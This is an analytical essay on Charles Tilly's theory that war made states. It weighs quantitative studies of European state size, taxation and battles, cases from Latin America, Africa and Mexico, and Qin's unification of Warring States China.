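In 1975 Tilly counted "some five hundred more or less independent political units" in the Europe of 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Cederman and colleagues credit him with a starting figure of about 200. The difference probably depends on what counts as independent. The Holy Roman Empire alone contained hundreds of lordships and free cities that largely governed themselves while acknowledging an emperor. The number of units fell by 95 per cent on the higher count and almost 88 per cent on the lower one.

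Tilly argued that war made states partly through selection. Before the twentieth century, he wrote, a state that didn't put considerable effort into war was likely to disappear, and each large war generally ended with fewer states than had entered it. From 1648 at the latest, the main European states, not only the victors, jointly negotiated the borders and rulers of the countries that had fought, so a state's survival could depend on a peace conference as well as on its army.

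Besides selection, Tilly considered adaptation under threat and emulation. He quoted the political scientist George Modelski, who thought some countries had become nation-states in a defensive reaction to a stronger power, as France did against Spain, and others by imitating one, as Russia did when Peter the Great followed Dutch examples. Tilly never worked out how much of the convergence each process explains.

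### Does more war mean more state?

In his 1985 essay, Tilly wrote that the size of a government varied directly with the effort it put into war, and inversely with the country's resources and how commercial its economy was. Two countries could therefore fight the same war and end up with very different administrations. Many readers have reduced the theory to "more war, more state", which captures only the first of these relationships.

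The 1990 book departs even further from the slogan. Tilly was explaining why states took different forms, such as city-republics and monarchies, which differed in kind and not only in degree. He later said he should have called his subject "state transformation". War could also weaken the centre, as it did when medieval kings paid their cavalry in land. Tilly claimed only that the major changes in European states came with war and preparation for war, so a war that ruins a government does not refute him. But almost any single outcome can be made to fit his theory by citing class structure or a lack of capital afterwards. Evidence that early modern warfare had, on balance, weakened central governments in Europe itself would count strongly against the theory.

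Martoccio argues that military and fiscal historians have found that, until the late seventeenth century, mercenary companies and private contractors fought more efficiently than armies under central control, and rulers who tried to take charge mostly got in the way. In 1633, only about 3,000 of the 85,000 men in Sweden's supposedly national army were Swedes. The hard problem for most governments was getting independent parties to cooperate, which they did through contracts, leagues and treaties. Florence ruled some nearby communities outright and others only partly, hired mercenaries by contract, joined leagues of cities and was still legally subject to the Holy Roman Emperor.

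The mercenaries are less of a problem for Tilly than they appear, because in his argument war builds states through the need for money, and mercenaries had to be paid. His capital-intensive path also involves a good deal of cooperation. Martoccio's point about timing is stronger. If private contractors had the advantage until about 1650, military competition rewarded centralized armies for only the last part of the thousand years Tilly covers, and before then it often rewarded something else.

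### What explains the wars?

The political theorist Benno Teschke makes a more basic objection in "After the Tilly Thesis", his chapter in Kaspersen and Strandsbjerg's *Does War Make States?* (2017). He argues that Tilly has no explanation of warfare, which makes Tilly's argument circular because it uses war to explain the state and the state to explain war.

In 1985 Tilly asked "Why war?" and answered briefly that a local lord who enlarged the area in which he monopolized violence collected more tribute, and that kings followed the same logic on a larger scale. This gives the process a starting point, so the explanation isn't circular in a damaging way. A war in one generation can leave behind the taxes that pay for a bigger war in the next, just as a business can grow by reinvesting its profits.

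Teschke's objection is stronger if he means that Tilly's explanation starts too late. The desire for tribute doesn't explain why conquest was such a good way to get it. In *The Myth of 1648* (2003), Teschke argued that lords and kings lived on what they could take from peasants, so gaining more land and peasants was their main way to get richer. If he is right, the same social order caused the wars and shaped the states that fought them. The pressure to expand would then depend on how rulers and elites made their living, and it could weaken when they found a better way to do so, even if no authority above states ever appeared.

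## When has war built states, and when has it not?

Tilly supported his argument with historical examples and rough counts of states, and for a long time his critics did the same. More recently, researchers have digitized old political maps, so they can measure the size of every European state at regular intervals and compare the results with lists of wars, battles and tax receipts. They can use these data to test the bellicist theory's claims that war enlarged states and that it strengthened governments at home, though evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

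### Did large states drive out small ones?

If war became so expensive that only large states could afford it, small states should have disappeared and the typical European state should have grown. Scott Abramson tested this in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), using maps of all European states from 1100 to 1790. He counted a territory as a state if no foreign army occupied it, it could tax, and it had its own executive. Legal status didn't matter, so Worms counts as a state from 1184, when it gained the right to collect its own taxes and tolls, although it belonged to the Holy Roman Empire. The county of Nassau counts as two states from 1255, when two brothers divided it.

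The average state more than doubled in area between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few enormous states pulled the average up. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, less than the area of modern Malta.

Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. Abramson found no sign that this changed during the "military revolution", the spread of siege cannon, new fortresses and large, drilled armies between roughly 1450 and 1700.

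He explains this by arguing that money could buy soldiers before the French Revolution, and that small trading states often had plenty of it. Fifteenth-century Venice had 60 per cent more revenue than France. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, whereas the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War had about 14,000. Tilly thought this advantage faded as wars grew larger, but Abramson's data show no such turning point before 1790.

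Abramson then asked why some parts of Europe stayed divided among so many rulers. He split the map into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and found more states in the squares with more townspeople. Towns might have caused the fragmentation, but independent princes might also have built up their capitals. To isolate the effect of towns, he used climate as an instrumental variable, something that shifts the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Medieval towns lived mainly on local grain, so they could grow when temperatures moved closer to the ideal for wheat, and princes couldn't control the temperature. Using only the urban growth that climate predicts, Abramson estimated that doubling a square's urban population added between 0.37 and 0.88 of a state.

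This works only if climate affected the number of states through towns alone. Good harvests might also have made rural lords richer and better able to defy a king. Abramson calculated that his result would remain statistically significant even if climate had a separate effect about a third as large as the one he estimated for towns.

His regional figures fit the bellicist theory better than his overall result does. States kept multiplying in the urban belt from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy. Elsewhere in Europe, the number of states began to fall in the early fifteenth century and their average size began to rise in the early sixteenth, about when the theory predicts.

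### Matching wars to borders

Abramson studied the sizes of states without data on wars. Cederman and colleagues matched his maps to a catalogue of 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790. They counted land that one state gained from another as war-related if the two had just fought on opposite sides, and as peaceful otherwise. This rule treats land that a weak state gave up under threat as a peaceful gain, so it probably understates the role of force.

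Cederman and colleagues then compared every pair of states in every five-year period, which gave them more than three million observations. Large states gained land slowly in peacetime, but in wartime they gained far more, mostly from smaller opponents. States that had already conquered a lot of land tended to conquer more in later wars, as one would expect if conquered provinces help to pay for the next campaign. This pattern held when the researchers compared each pair of states only with itself over time, but it faded when they did the same for individual states in a simpler analysis.

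The great powers differed in how much of their land they gained through war. Prussia and Russia gained most of their new land in Europe that way. The Habsburgs relied heavily on marriages at first, but after the Ottoman siege of Vienna in 1683 they conquered large territories in the south-east. France gained slightly more land peacefully than through war after 1490, although it had taken a good deal by force earlier in the fifteenth century.

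The idea that war worked by eliminating states has much less support. Cederman and colleagues found only a weak association between war as such and the death of a state. They confirmed that large states died more often than small ones, but this pattern held in peacetime and reversed in wartime. They also point out that many states ended for reasons such as dynastic unions. They conclude that war drove the expansion of the great powers, but they find little support for a drastic "Darwinian" process based on conquest and absorption alone.

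### Why the two studies differ

Both studies use the same maps, so their findings differ mainly because they measure different things. If one state on a continent of 100 equal states conquered 49 others, half the continent would have a single ruler. Yet the median state would be the same size as before, because 50 of the 51 remaining states would be unchanged. Abramson's measures of the typical state would barely change.

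Cederman and colleagues use the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of the states' shares of the territory. It equals the probability that two randomly chosen points lie in the same state. In the imaginary continent it jumps from 0.01 to about 0.26. In Europe it rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, while the number of states fell only from 263 to 215.

Abramson's data begin in 1100, and the number of states was rising all over Europe until the early thirteenth century. Tilly dated the new phase of conquest from about 1490, so this earlier fragmentation isn't evidence against his account.

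A state's survival is also a poor guide to its military strength. An abbey with a few villages could last for centuries because its neighbours preferred to leave it alone, or because each would have objected to another taking it. A large kingdom could vanish in peacetime because its heiress married a foreign king. Both cases count against large states in Abramson's survival figures, although neither state had been tested in war. Cederman and colleagues come closer to measuring the effects of war by tracking changes in borders.

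But Abramson's result matters more for the claim that states had to reform or be destroyed. If this had been the usual choice, far more small states should have disappeared. The net loss was 48 out of 263 states in three centuries, so selection was slow, and most rulers had little reason to think that their state would disappear in their lifetime.

After 1790, Napoleon's wars pushed the index above 0.3, where it stayed throughout the nineteenth century. It fell after the First World War and reached 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, leaving Europe about as fragmented as it was in the early seventeenth century. Cederman and colleagues suggest that nationalism and international norms against conquest reversed the trend, and concede that Tilly's theory doesn't fully account for either.

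### When is a tax system worth building?

Neither study measures taxes or officials, so neither shows whether war strengthened governments at home. Gennaioli and Voth (2012) take up this question in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*. They note that medieval kings fought constantly but built very little administration. After 1500, the combined revenue of the major European powers rose from 214 tons of silver a year to about 4,400 tons around 1780, and revenue per head rose eightfold. The growth was very uneven, with England's revenue increasing 78-fold while Venice's only doubled. War was common before and after 1500, so it can't explain the growth by itself. Gennaioli and Voth attribute it to a change in how much money it took to win.

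In their model, two rulers each decide how many districts to tax directly, instead of leaving them to local lords who keep the proceeds. To take over a district, a ruler has to crush its lord or buy him off. He begins with the most compliant lords, so each further district costs him more. If war then breaks out, both rulers spend all their current revenue on it, and the winner collects the revenue of both countries in the next period.

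The danger of war affects the ruler's decision in two opposing ways. Suppose he can raise an extra pound of revenue in each of two periods. In peace he enjoys both pounds. In a war he spends the first on his army and, at even odds, keeps only half of the second on average. He therefore loses three quarters of his gain from the extra tax, which is a reason to build less. But spending the extra pound on the army also improves his chance of winning the war, and the winner gets both countries' revenue.

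Gennaioli and Voth solve a simple version in which the two countries have equal populations. A ruler's probability of winning is one half plus λ (lambda) times his lead in revenue, so λ measures how far money decides wars. Let A be the revenue he would choose if war were impossible, and θ (theta) the probability of war. He then chooses a revenue of

R = A × (1 − ¾θ) ÷ (1 − λθA)

The top of the fraction contains what he expects to lose through war, and the bottom contains what he gains from better odds. The threat of war raises his revenue above A only if λ × A is greater than ¾. In a divided country the lords resist more, so A is smaller and λ must be higher before the threat of war makes it worth building anything.

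Two imaginary kingdoms, Osk and Marn, illustrate this. Without a threat of war, Osk would raise £100 million and Marn, whose nobles are harder to control, would raise £90 million. Now suppose the chance of war is 40 per cent and a lead of £10 million adds 8 percentage points to a ruler's chance of winning, so that λ is 0.008 per million. Osk's revenue is then 100 × 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.32), or about £103 million, and Marn's is 90 × 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.288), or about £88 million. The same threat leads Osk to build up its tax system and Marn to cut back.

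| What a £10 million lead adds to the chance of winning | Osk's revenue | Marn's revenue | Osk's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no danger of war) | £100m | £90m | |
| 2 percentage points | £76m | £68m | 52% |
| 8 percentage points | £103m | £88m | 62% |
| 10 percentage points | £117m | £98m | 68% |

Both kingdoms build less than they would in a peaceful world when money matters little, and more when it matters a great deal. In the second case, though, Osk's lead grows from £10 million to £18 million. The example uses two similar kingdoms because the simple formula for the odds breaks down if one is far richer. If Osk also had more people, the gap would widen further, because in the model the larger country responds to a rival's reforms by reforming more and the smaller one by reforming less.

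The importance of money in war also determines who attacks. When money hardly affects who wins, the poorer ruler has more reason to start a war, because he has a fair chance of capturing a richer country's revenue. War then tends to take revenue from the states that have built the most. When money is decisive, the richer ruler attacks, and war helps strong states grow.

Divided countries can sometimes still build stronger states, because a ruler who guarantees local elites a share of the revenue, for example through a parliament, faces less resistance. Gennaioli and Voth interpret England's settlement after 1688 this way, since Parliament gained more control and the crown far more revenue.

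### Battles and tax receipts

Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 battles from 1500 to 1800 and checked how often the side with more tax revenue won. Before 1650, that side won only 14 of the 57 battles in their table. After 1650, it won 185 of 313. The improvement wasn't steady. Between 1700 and 1750 it won 35 battles and lost 34, and more than two fifths of the battles after 1650 took place in the last quarter of the eighteenth century.

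Once they allowed for population and the size of the revenue gap, the richer side's chance of winning was about 30 percentage points higher after 1650 than before. This supports their view that wealth became more useful in war. But a rise in λ means, more specifically, that each additional unit of revenue came to buy a bigger advantage. They found no significant evidence of this when they tested it directly, though that analysis included only 42 battles from before 1650, which may be too few to detect it.

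Gennaioli and Voth measured how divided a country was by counting the separate states that had existed in 1300 on the territory it held in 1500. A country with one standard deviation more of these predecessor states collected about 18 grams of silver less per person each year, which is half the average. The difference was close to zero before 1650, but after that each additional predecessor state was associated with about 2.8 grams less. The results for ethnic division point the same way, but they aren't statistically significant once one accounts for repeated observations of the same countries. Gennaioli and Voth say that they are checking whether the correlations fit their model, and that they don't claim to have identified causes.

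Spain and England raised similar amounts per head in 1500. Spain had about 163,000 soldiers and sailors in 1550, far more than England's 66,000. But Castile paid most of the taxes, while Spain's other kingdoms defended their old exemptions. When the Count-Duke of Olivares, the king's chief minister, tried to spread the burden during the Thirty Years War, Catalonia, Portugal and Naples rebelled. By 1700 Spain had only 63,000 men under arms, and England had 191,000. Spain had dropped out of the competition but survived as an independent state, unlike Poland, which was also divided and poorly funded.

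### Dynasties, the Church and trade

Some scholars think that other forces caused much of what is attributed to war. Gorski and Sharma, as Cederman and colleagues summarize them, argue that kings cared most about their family line. As primogeniture spread, the eldest son inherited a realm that earlier rulers would have divided among several sons, and marriages joined such realms together. Anna Grzymala-Busse emphasizes medieval institutions, above all the Catholic Church, and argues that war sometimes interrupted territorial growth. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, sets out the case for trade. Merchants wanted standard weights, coins and written laws, and a king who wanted more revenue had good reason to provide them. He also points out that Norman and French kings already had fairly successful administrations in the thirteenth century, before gunpowder transformed war. These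 accounts probably explain the origins of many institutions and large realms better than the bellicist theory does, but they don't explain as well why revenue grew so fast after 1500. They also overlap with the bellicist theory, since peace treaties after wars often arranged the dynastic marriages, as Cederman and colleagues note.

### Wars that left debts behind

If war builds states in general, it should have done so outside Europe as well. Young (2022), in *Testing Tilly*, compared countries in Europe, Asia and Africa up to 1600 and concluded that war had built states outside Europe too. In her model, a country with 15 or more conflicts has an 88 per cent chance of having a strong state and less than a 1 per cent chance of having a weak one. With fewer than five conflicts, the chance of a weak state is more than 17 per cent.

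This evidence is weaker than it appears. A country scores as "strong" mainly if a local government above the tribal level ruled most of its present territory, so we can infer little from the score about taxes or officials. The data on wars come from a single reference book. Organized states tend to leave better records of their wars than societies without writing, so the result may partly reflect better records rather than an effect of war on states. Young also left out controls for region because they made the estimates unstable, so the result may reflect broad differences between continents.

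Latin America is the best-known counterexample. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Centeno concluded that the region's wars after independence mostly left debts rather than strong states. Most were limited wars, and governments paid for them with loans, printed money and customs duties, none of which required much contact with ordinary taxpayers. Many landowners feared the peasants and slaves around them more than a neighbouring country, and had little wish to arm the population or let officials look into their wealth. The new governments also lacked a working administration that a war could have enlarged.

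Even victory could reduce the need for domestic taxes. In the War of the Pacific (1879–1883), Chile took rich nitrate fields from Peru and Bolivia. It could then fund its government largely from export duties and cut taxes at home.

Luis Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In* (2021) partly revives the bellicist theory for Latin America. He argues that the countries that won their wars in the nineteenth century later built stronger states than those that lost. If he is right, a study that only measures whether a country fought will average two opposite effects and may find no effect. Victory and defeat also matter in Gennaioli and Voth's model, but Schenoni focuses on what happens to institutions afterwards, when defeat has discredited the people who were building them.

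In *States and Power in Africa* (2000), the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst gave a different explanation for weak states. Much of Africa had plenty of land and few people. A ruler who taxed heavily risked losing his subjects, who could move elsewhere, and administering a thinly settled district cost more than its people would pay in taxes. Precolonial rulers therefore competed for people more than for land. After independence, African governments agreed to keep the colonial borders, and other countries recognised them. A government that controlled little beyond its capital could still count on keeping its borders, so it had no urgent military reason to extend its administration.

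Africa did have wars before colonial rule, and Herbst's argument doesn't imply that they had no effect. According to Cederman and colleagues, Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato found that past warfare in Africa produced "special-interest states", which combine high fiscal capacity with much internal conflict. War may therefore help a government collect taxes without making the country more united or peaceful.

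Didac Queralt's *Pawned States* (2022) explains why a ruler who needs money may still not raise taxes. In the nineteenth century, governments all over the world could borrow in London and other financial centres. Foreign lenders wanted interest and collateral but, unlike taxpayers, didn't ask for a parliament. Tilly expected war debts to lead to permanent taxes, but Queralt points out that a government can also default, or hand its creditors a source of revenue such as the customs house.

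To test this, he compared wars fought when countries could borrow abroad with wars fought during international credit crises. A banking crisis in Europe is mostly unrelated to a border war on another continent, so the comparison reasonably approximates an experiment. Countries that had to fight without foreign credit developed greater fiscal capacity, and the difference persisted for generations. Wars fought when countries could borrow abroad had no such effect.

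### Threats that divide a country

Galindo-Silva (2020), in *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity*, doubts the common assumption that a foreign enemy reliably unites people behind their government. He reports that 62 per cent of countries that had a military dispute with another state between 1946 and 2000 also had a civil war. More than 67 per cent of civil wars occurred within two years of such a dispute, which could be a display of force rather than actual fighting. If he counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, the figure drops to at least 12 per cent.

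The 67 per cent is less striking than it sounds, because two years on either side of a given year make a five-year window. If a country had disputes at random in one year out of five, 67 per cent of such windows would contain at least one. Galindo-Silva also finds that countries with more disputes had more years of civil war, even after he controls for ethnic division, legal origin and constraints on the executive. So there is probably some connection, but it could run in either direction. A foreign threat may encourage rebels, and a civil war may encourage neighbours to interfere.

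His two examples from Mexico are more informative, because they show how one country responded to two invasions less than 20 years apart. In July 1829 Spanish troops landed in an attempt to reconquer their former colony. Mexico's factions suspended their quarrels, and Congress gave President Vicente Guerrero extraordinary powers. In September he introduced the first national income tax in independent Mexico. This is what the bellicist theory predicts, except that the tax lasted only two years.

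The war with the United States from 1846 to 1848 was a greater danger, but it divided the country. General Paredes marched the reserve army to the capital, rather than the border, to seize power. In February 1847, as American forces threatened central Mexico, units of the National Guard fought each other in Mexico City. The government decided to mortgage or sell Church property rather than attempt another income tax, partly because hardly anyone trusted it to spend money honestly.

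Galindo-Silva builds a model around this difference. A government can lose office through an invasion, a civil war or an election, and it invests in taxation only if it expects to stay in office long enough to use the revenue. A foreign threat makes this investment more likely when it persuades the opposition to support the government, and less likely when the opposition sees a chance to rebel. The government must also be free enough from constraints to spend some of the new revenue on itself. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, by contrast, constraints make it easier to build a tax system. The two models make different assumptions about who resists and why, and the evidence doesn't yet settle which is more realistic.

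### The conditions

War seems to strengthen governments at home only when most of the following conditions hold. No study has tested all of them together.

- **Winning depends on something that a government can obtain by reforming itself.** In Europe this was mainly money, and mainly after 1650. A ruler gains little from a better tax system if a poorer enemy is just as likely to beat him.
- **The ruler has no easier way to get it.** Foreign loans, export duties on a valuable mineral and weapons from a powerful ally can all take the place of taxation. The evidence for this condition is fairly strong, because Queralt could compare wars with and without access to credit.
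- **The ruler can defeat his opponents at home or win them over.** Spain's kingdoms and Mexico's generals prevented reform in the middle of major wars. A parliament may help, as it did in England, but Poland's assembly of nobles blocked reform.
- **Losing would cost the ruler something he values.** This could be his throne, a province or the state itself. The pressure is weaker where other countries guarantee the borders, or where a small state is safe because its larger neighbours are watching each other.
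- **The danger lasts long enough for new institutions to become established.** Prussia's war commissaries became permanent because the army did. Mexico's income tax disappeared soon after the Spanish threat had passed. Researchers have studied this condition less than the others, and it isn't clear how long is long enough.

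## What happened in Warring States China, where competition ended in one empire?

In ancient China the state of Qin conquered all the others, which no state ever managed in Europe, although several tried. By 221 BCE Qin had destroyed its last six great rivals, and its king took the title of First Emperor. This is probably the best historical case for the claim that states must reform or disappear, but nearly all the great powers that disappeared at the end had reformed too.

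### From 148 states to one

The kings of the Zhou dynasty had granted land to their relatives, who ruled it much as feudal lords did in medieval Europe. After an attack drove the dynasty out of its capital in 771 BCE, the lords became independent in practice and fought one another. Historians call the years from 770 to 481 BCE the Spring and Autumn period, and those from 480 to 221 BCE the Warring States period. *State Formation and Bureaucratization* (Chen, 2024) reports that records mention about 148 states in the first period, and that only 22 survived into the second. Seven of these dominated the Warring States period: Qin, Qi, Chu, Yan, Han, Zhao and Wei. The last three had been a single great power, Jin, until its leading noble families divided it in 453 BCE.

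About 85 per cent of the 148 recorded Chinese states disappeared in three centuries, whereas Europe lost less than a fifth of its states between 1490 and 1790. Many of the Chinese states were tiny, and they may not all have existed at the same time, but competition clearly eliminated states much faster in China.

A ruler who conquered new land could grant it as a fief to a noble, who kept the taxes and commanded his own troops. Or he could make it a county, run by a magistrate he appointed and could dismiss, and keep the taxes and troops for himself. Jin and Chu had created the first seven known counties by 674 BCE. Of the counties Chen could date, 60 come from the Spring and Autumn period and 178 from the Warring States period.

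### Shang Yang's reforms

Qin lay on the western edge of the Warring States world, and between 419 and 385 BCE it lost much strategic land to Wei. Lord Xiao came to power in 361 and invited foreign advisers to suggest how to restore Qin's former standing. Among those who came was Gongsun Yang, later called Shang Yang, a nobleman from a minor state who had failed to advance in Wei. Pines (2024), in *Shang Yang and The Book of Lord Shang*, recounts that Shang Yang defeated his conservative opponents in a court debate in 359 and became chief minister. Two rounds of reform followed, in 356 and 350.

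Most of what we know about Shang Yang's reforms comes from a biography that the historian Sima Qian wrote more than two centuries later. Pines considers it embellished but not pure fiction, since excavated documents confirm some of it. He also thinks it highly likely that some reforms began before Shang Yang arrived and that many matured only after his death. Household registration probably predates his arrival, because Sima Qian elsewhere dates Qin's register to 375 BCE.

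Officials used the register to identify whom they could tax and conscript. Sima Qian writes that a family with two or more grown men under one roof paid a double levy, which gave sons a reason to set up their own farms and become separate taxpayers. Officials also put households into groups of five and ten, whose members had to report one another's crimes or share the punishment. A man who wanted to avoid his duties then had to hide from his neighbours, whom the state did not have to pay, as well as from the magistrate.

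Qin granted land to all registered men to encourage them to produce more, then taxed most of the output. Victoria Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), cites an estimate that the state took nearly two thirds of a household's output, though she notes that nobody has studied the total burden systematically. In 350 BCE, according to his biography, Shang Yang combined towns and villages into 31 counties, each under an appointed magistrate. Qin eventually had a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that reached individual households, so no local lord stood between the court and its taxpayers.

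Pines regards the ranks of merit as the boldest reform. The system eventually had twenty ranks, open to most men whatever their birth. A soldier could earn the lower ones by cutting off enemies' heads, and a rich man could buy them with grain, so the system rewarded both fighting and farming. LibreTexts' *Earned Social Rank* puts the reward for one head at one rank and five acres. Higher ranks brought more land, slaves to work it and the right to buy off certain punishments. A man could normally pass his rank to only one heir, who received a lower one, so a family had to keep serving to keep its position. The ranks made status depend on the state instead of on noble descent. They also gave conscripts a strong reason to fight, and those who deserted or surrendered risked torture and death.

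Little of this was entirely new. Counties came from Jin and Chu, and Hui says that Qin modelled its reforms above all on those of Wei, which had begun to reform in 445 BCE. According to a later tradition, Shang Yang brought the law code of Wei's chief reformer to Qin. Other states already rewarded soldiers, but their schemes were less well designed. The philosopher Xunzi, writing in the third century BCE, complained that because Wei exempted its picked soldiers' households from tax, a larger army left it with less revenue. Hui attributes Qin's advantage to its comprehensive use of measures that its rivals had tried only in part.

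Qin therefore largely copied its reforms from other states, through a foreign adviser, and did so after a real military threat. But Qin had lost territory without coming close to destruction, and its rulers soon wanted more than safety. *The Book of Lord Shang*, which Pines attributes to Shang Yang and his followers, treats a rich country and a strong army as the first step towards ruling the whole Chinese world. By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BCE, and 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BCE.

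### Why Qin succeeded and Napoleon failed

Many international relations theorists expect a state to be stopped from conquering all the others because its rivals will ally against it and each new conquest will take more resources and bring in less. Hui argues that a conqueror can overcome both obstacles, and that its success depends largely on how it raises soldiers and money. She distinguishes "self-strengthening reforms", which improve the state's own administration, from "self-weakening expedients", which rely on private suppliers of troops, money and officials.

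| What the ruler needs | Self-strengthening reform | Self-weakening expedient |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Conscript the population | Hire mercenaries through contractors |
| Money | Tax directly and promote production | Use tax contractors and borrow |
| Officials | Appoint people on merit | Sell offices |

The early Chinese powers mostly chose the reforms, while France and the Habsburgs mostly chose the expedients. Hui argues that mercenaries were so expensive that both courts were constantly close to bankruptcy. Lenders took control of future revenue, and unpaid soldiers mutinied. The two powers could beat weaker neighbours but rarely had the officials to govern and tax what they took, so conquest didn't pay for further conquest. Europe stayed divided partly because its strongest states were too badly organised to unite it.

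Revolutionary France finally introduced conscription, direct rule and national taxation, and Napoleon came close to dominating the continent. But he relied on allies for half of the army of about 600,000 men that he led into Russia in 1812, and several of those allies changed sides. Hui compares this army with the one Qin sent against Chu in the 220s BCE, which was about the same size but came entirely from Qin's own population, even though France alone probably had more people than all the Warring States combined.

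Reform was only part of Qin's success. Qin promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he broke his alliance with Qi, then handed over only six. It bribed officials in rival courts to have capable generals dismissed, and it killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that their states could not recover. Qin's rivals made its success easier by fighting one another in 27 of the 95 wars. Qin's 51 offensive wars provoked only eight allied responses, and only three of these defeated it.

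The six also had trouble keeping up with Qin's reforms. Hui says all of them had adopted some self-strengthening measures, but by 284 BCE, when Qin had become the obvious threat, all except Zhao had suffered severe defeats and were least able to reform when they most needed to. Han and Wei began handing over territory without a fight. By 257 Qin held about half the land in the system, and between 230 and 221 it conquered Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi, in that order.

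Wei began reforming almost ninety years before Shang Yang's first measures and was for a time the leading power, but it still disappeared. A large state in this system probably could not survive without reforming, but reform saved only one of the seven.

### Doubts about Hui's comparison

Two groups of states 2,000 years apart differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute the outcome to any one difference. Hui rejects the idea that geography protected Europe, because mountains and great rivers also separated the Chinese states. But none of Qin's rivals was an island, whereas the sea separated Napoleon's army from Britain, which Hui herself credits with financing the resistance to him. Her case against weapons as the explanation is more convincing, since it would be odd if swords and crossbows had favoured conquest while heavy artillery favoured defence.

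Her treatment of borrowing may also depend on hindsight. She argues that loans weakened France and the Habsburgs because they relied on a few financiers, but strengthened Britain because its public credit rested on a better administration that could draw on the general population. This distinction is reasonable, and Brewer's work on British officials supports it. But if we can tell a good loan from a bad one only after seeing who won, the theory explains much less than it seems to. An independent measure of each state's administration before its major wars would help test the distinction.

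It is also uncertain how much of Qin's victory came from reform and how much from treachery. Hui thinks Qin probably couldn't have won without its ruthless tactics, and notes that an alliance under a single general defeated it as late as 247 BCE. Qin escaped by bribing people in Wei to spread rumours about the general, and Wei's king dismissed him. If the king had ignored the rumours, the same reforms might have led to a longer stalemate.

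### Did war cause the bureaucracy?

Hui asks what reforms did for states at war, while sociologists have argued about whether war caused the reforms. *War and Bureaucratization in Qin China* (Kiser and Cai, 2003) argues that centuries of fighting weakened the aristocracy until it could no longer stop rulers from replacing it with officials. War also encouraged road building, provided an organisational model and trained disciplined men who could staff an administration.

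Dingxin Zhao (2004), in *Spurious Causation in a Historical Process*, replied that the dates do not fit, because most of the large wars came after the main reforms. The reforms took place between about 450 and 350 BCE. Wars before 405 were mostly small and short, and of the 20 Warring States wars with more than 20,000 reported casualties, he counted 15 between 317 and 256. He concluded that bureaucracy made the huge wars possible, because officials could mobilize most of the adult men.

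He also argued that war had at first made nobles stronger. The dukes of Jin gave much of the land they conquered to great families, who eventually became more powerful than the dukes. In 546 BCE Jin made a truce with Chu, its main rival, and with less to fear from outside, the families fought one another even harder. Three of the six greatest families were gone by 453 BCE, and the other three divided Jin among themselves. The new rulers knew from experience that powerful nobles could take a duke's power, so they appointed officials who were too weak to take theirs.

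Kiser and Cai's reply, published with Zhao's comment, objects that he measured war only by the number of casualties. A war was under way in about three quarters of the years between 722 and 222 BCE, and frequent small wars can wear down an aristocracy as surely as a few large ones. They also point out that, of the six states they list, all but Wei began to reform after 405. The new rulers were nobles by birth, but they abolished noble privileges because this served their interests as rulers. Kiser and Cai doubt that they could have done so if the nobility as a whole had still been strong.

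Zhao is probably right that enormous battles didn't start the process. The state of Zhao began its reforms only two years after his date for the first large-scale war, and most of the bloodiest wars came much later. Kiser and Cai better explain why other nobles failed to block the reforms. But in Jin, the great families largely destroyed each other. In 514 BCE, for example, six of them wiped out two others, and the confiscated land became ten counties. So whether "war" weakened the aristocracy depends on whether civil war counts, and civil war is a different cause from rivalry between states.

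The disagreement is narrower for the later reforms. Zhao accepts that Wei's new strength threatened its neighbours, including Qin, and led them to reform in turn. According to Chen's summary, Zhao's 2015 book, *The Confucian-Legalist State*, traces centralization to prolonged and inconclusive warfare. In her review of the book, Hui finds his argument very close to her own and to Tilly's.

Chen's own research suggests that the kind of war affected how rulers governed their districts. She studied 95 districts in Jin and Chu between 772 and 496 BCE, some of them fiefs owned by lords and others counties run by salaried magistrates. Border districts were about 28 percentage points more likely to be fiefs than interior ones, and having a strong neighbour raised the likelihood by about 40 points. She argues that a lord will defend his district harder than a magistrate would because he loses everything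 if the enemy takes it. For distant attacks, the ruler prefers a magistrate, whom he can dismiss for refusing to march. Turning a district into a county was associated with about 0.3 more attacks per decade at a distance of 51 to 150 miles, an increase of roughly a quarter.

These are correlations from a small and incomplete record, and Chen doesn't know which districts sent troops to which battles. But if she is right, danger from abroad sometimes led rulers to give power away, and they centralized mainly out of ambition. She suggests that later rulers centralized more widely partly because they could choose from a growing number of literate men of modest birth, who were less able to bargain for land of their own.

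### After the last rival fell

Shang Yang's patron died in 338 BCE, and Qin's new ruler soon had Shang Yang executed on a charge of plotting rebellion. Qin kept his reforms and went on expanding for more than a century.

The resulting empire lasted only about fifteen years. Hui argues that unification ended the balance of power but not the growing burden of expansion. The First Emperor sent armies beyond several frontiers at once and demanded still more taxes, military service and forced labour. Obeying could now mean exhaustion or starvation, so people had little to lose by rebelling. Revolts broke out soon after his death in 210 BC, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC. The ranks of merit may have made things worse, because people rose through them mainly by fighting and had fewer chances to advance once the great wars were over.

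This ending complicates the idea that competition rewards the best-organised state. Qin's methods were very good for defeating other states but much less good for governing their people afterwards, which its wars had not tested. Its victory also ended the competition, so officials in the new empire no longer had to fear that a neighbouring kingdom would tax more efficiently or copy and improve on their methods.

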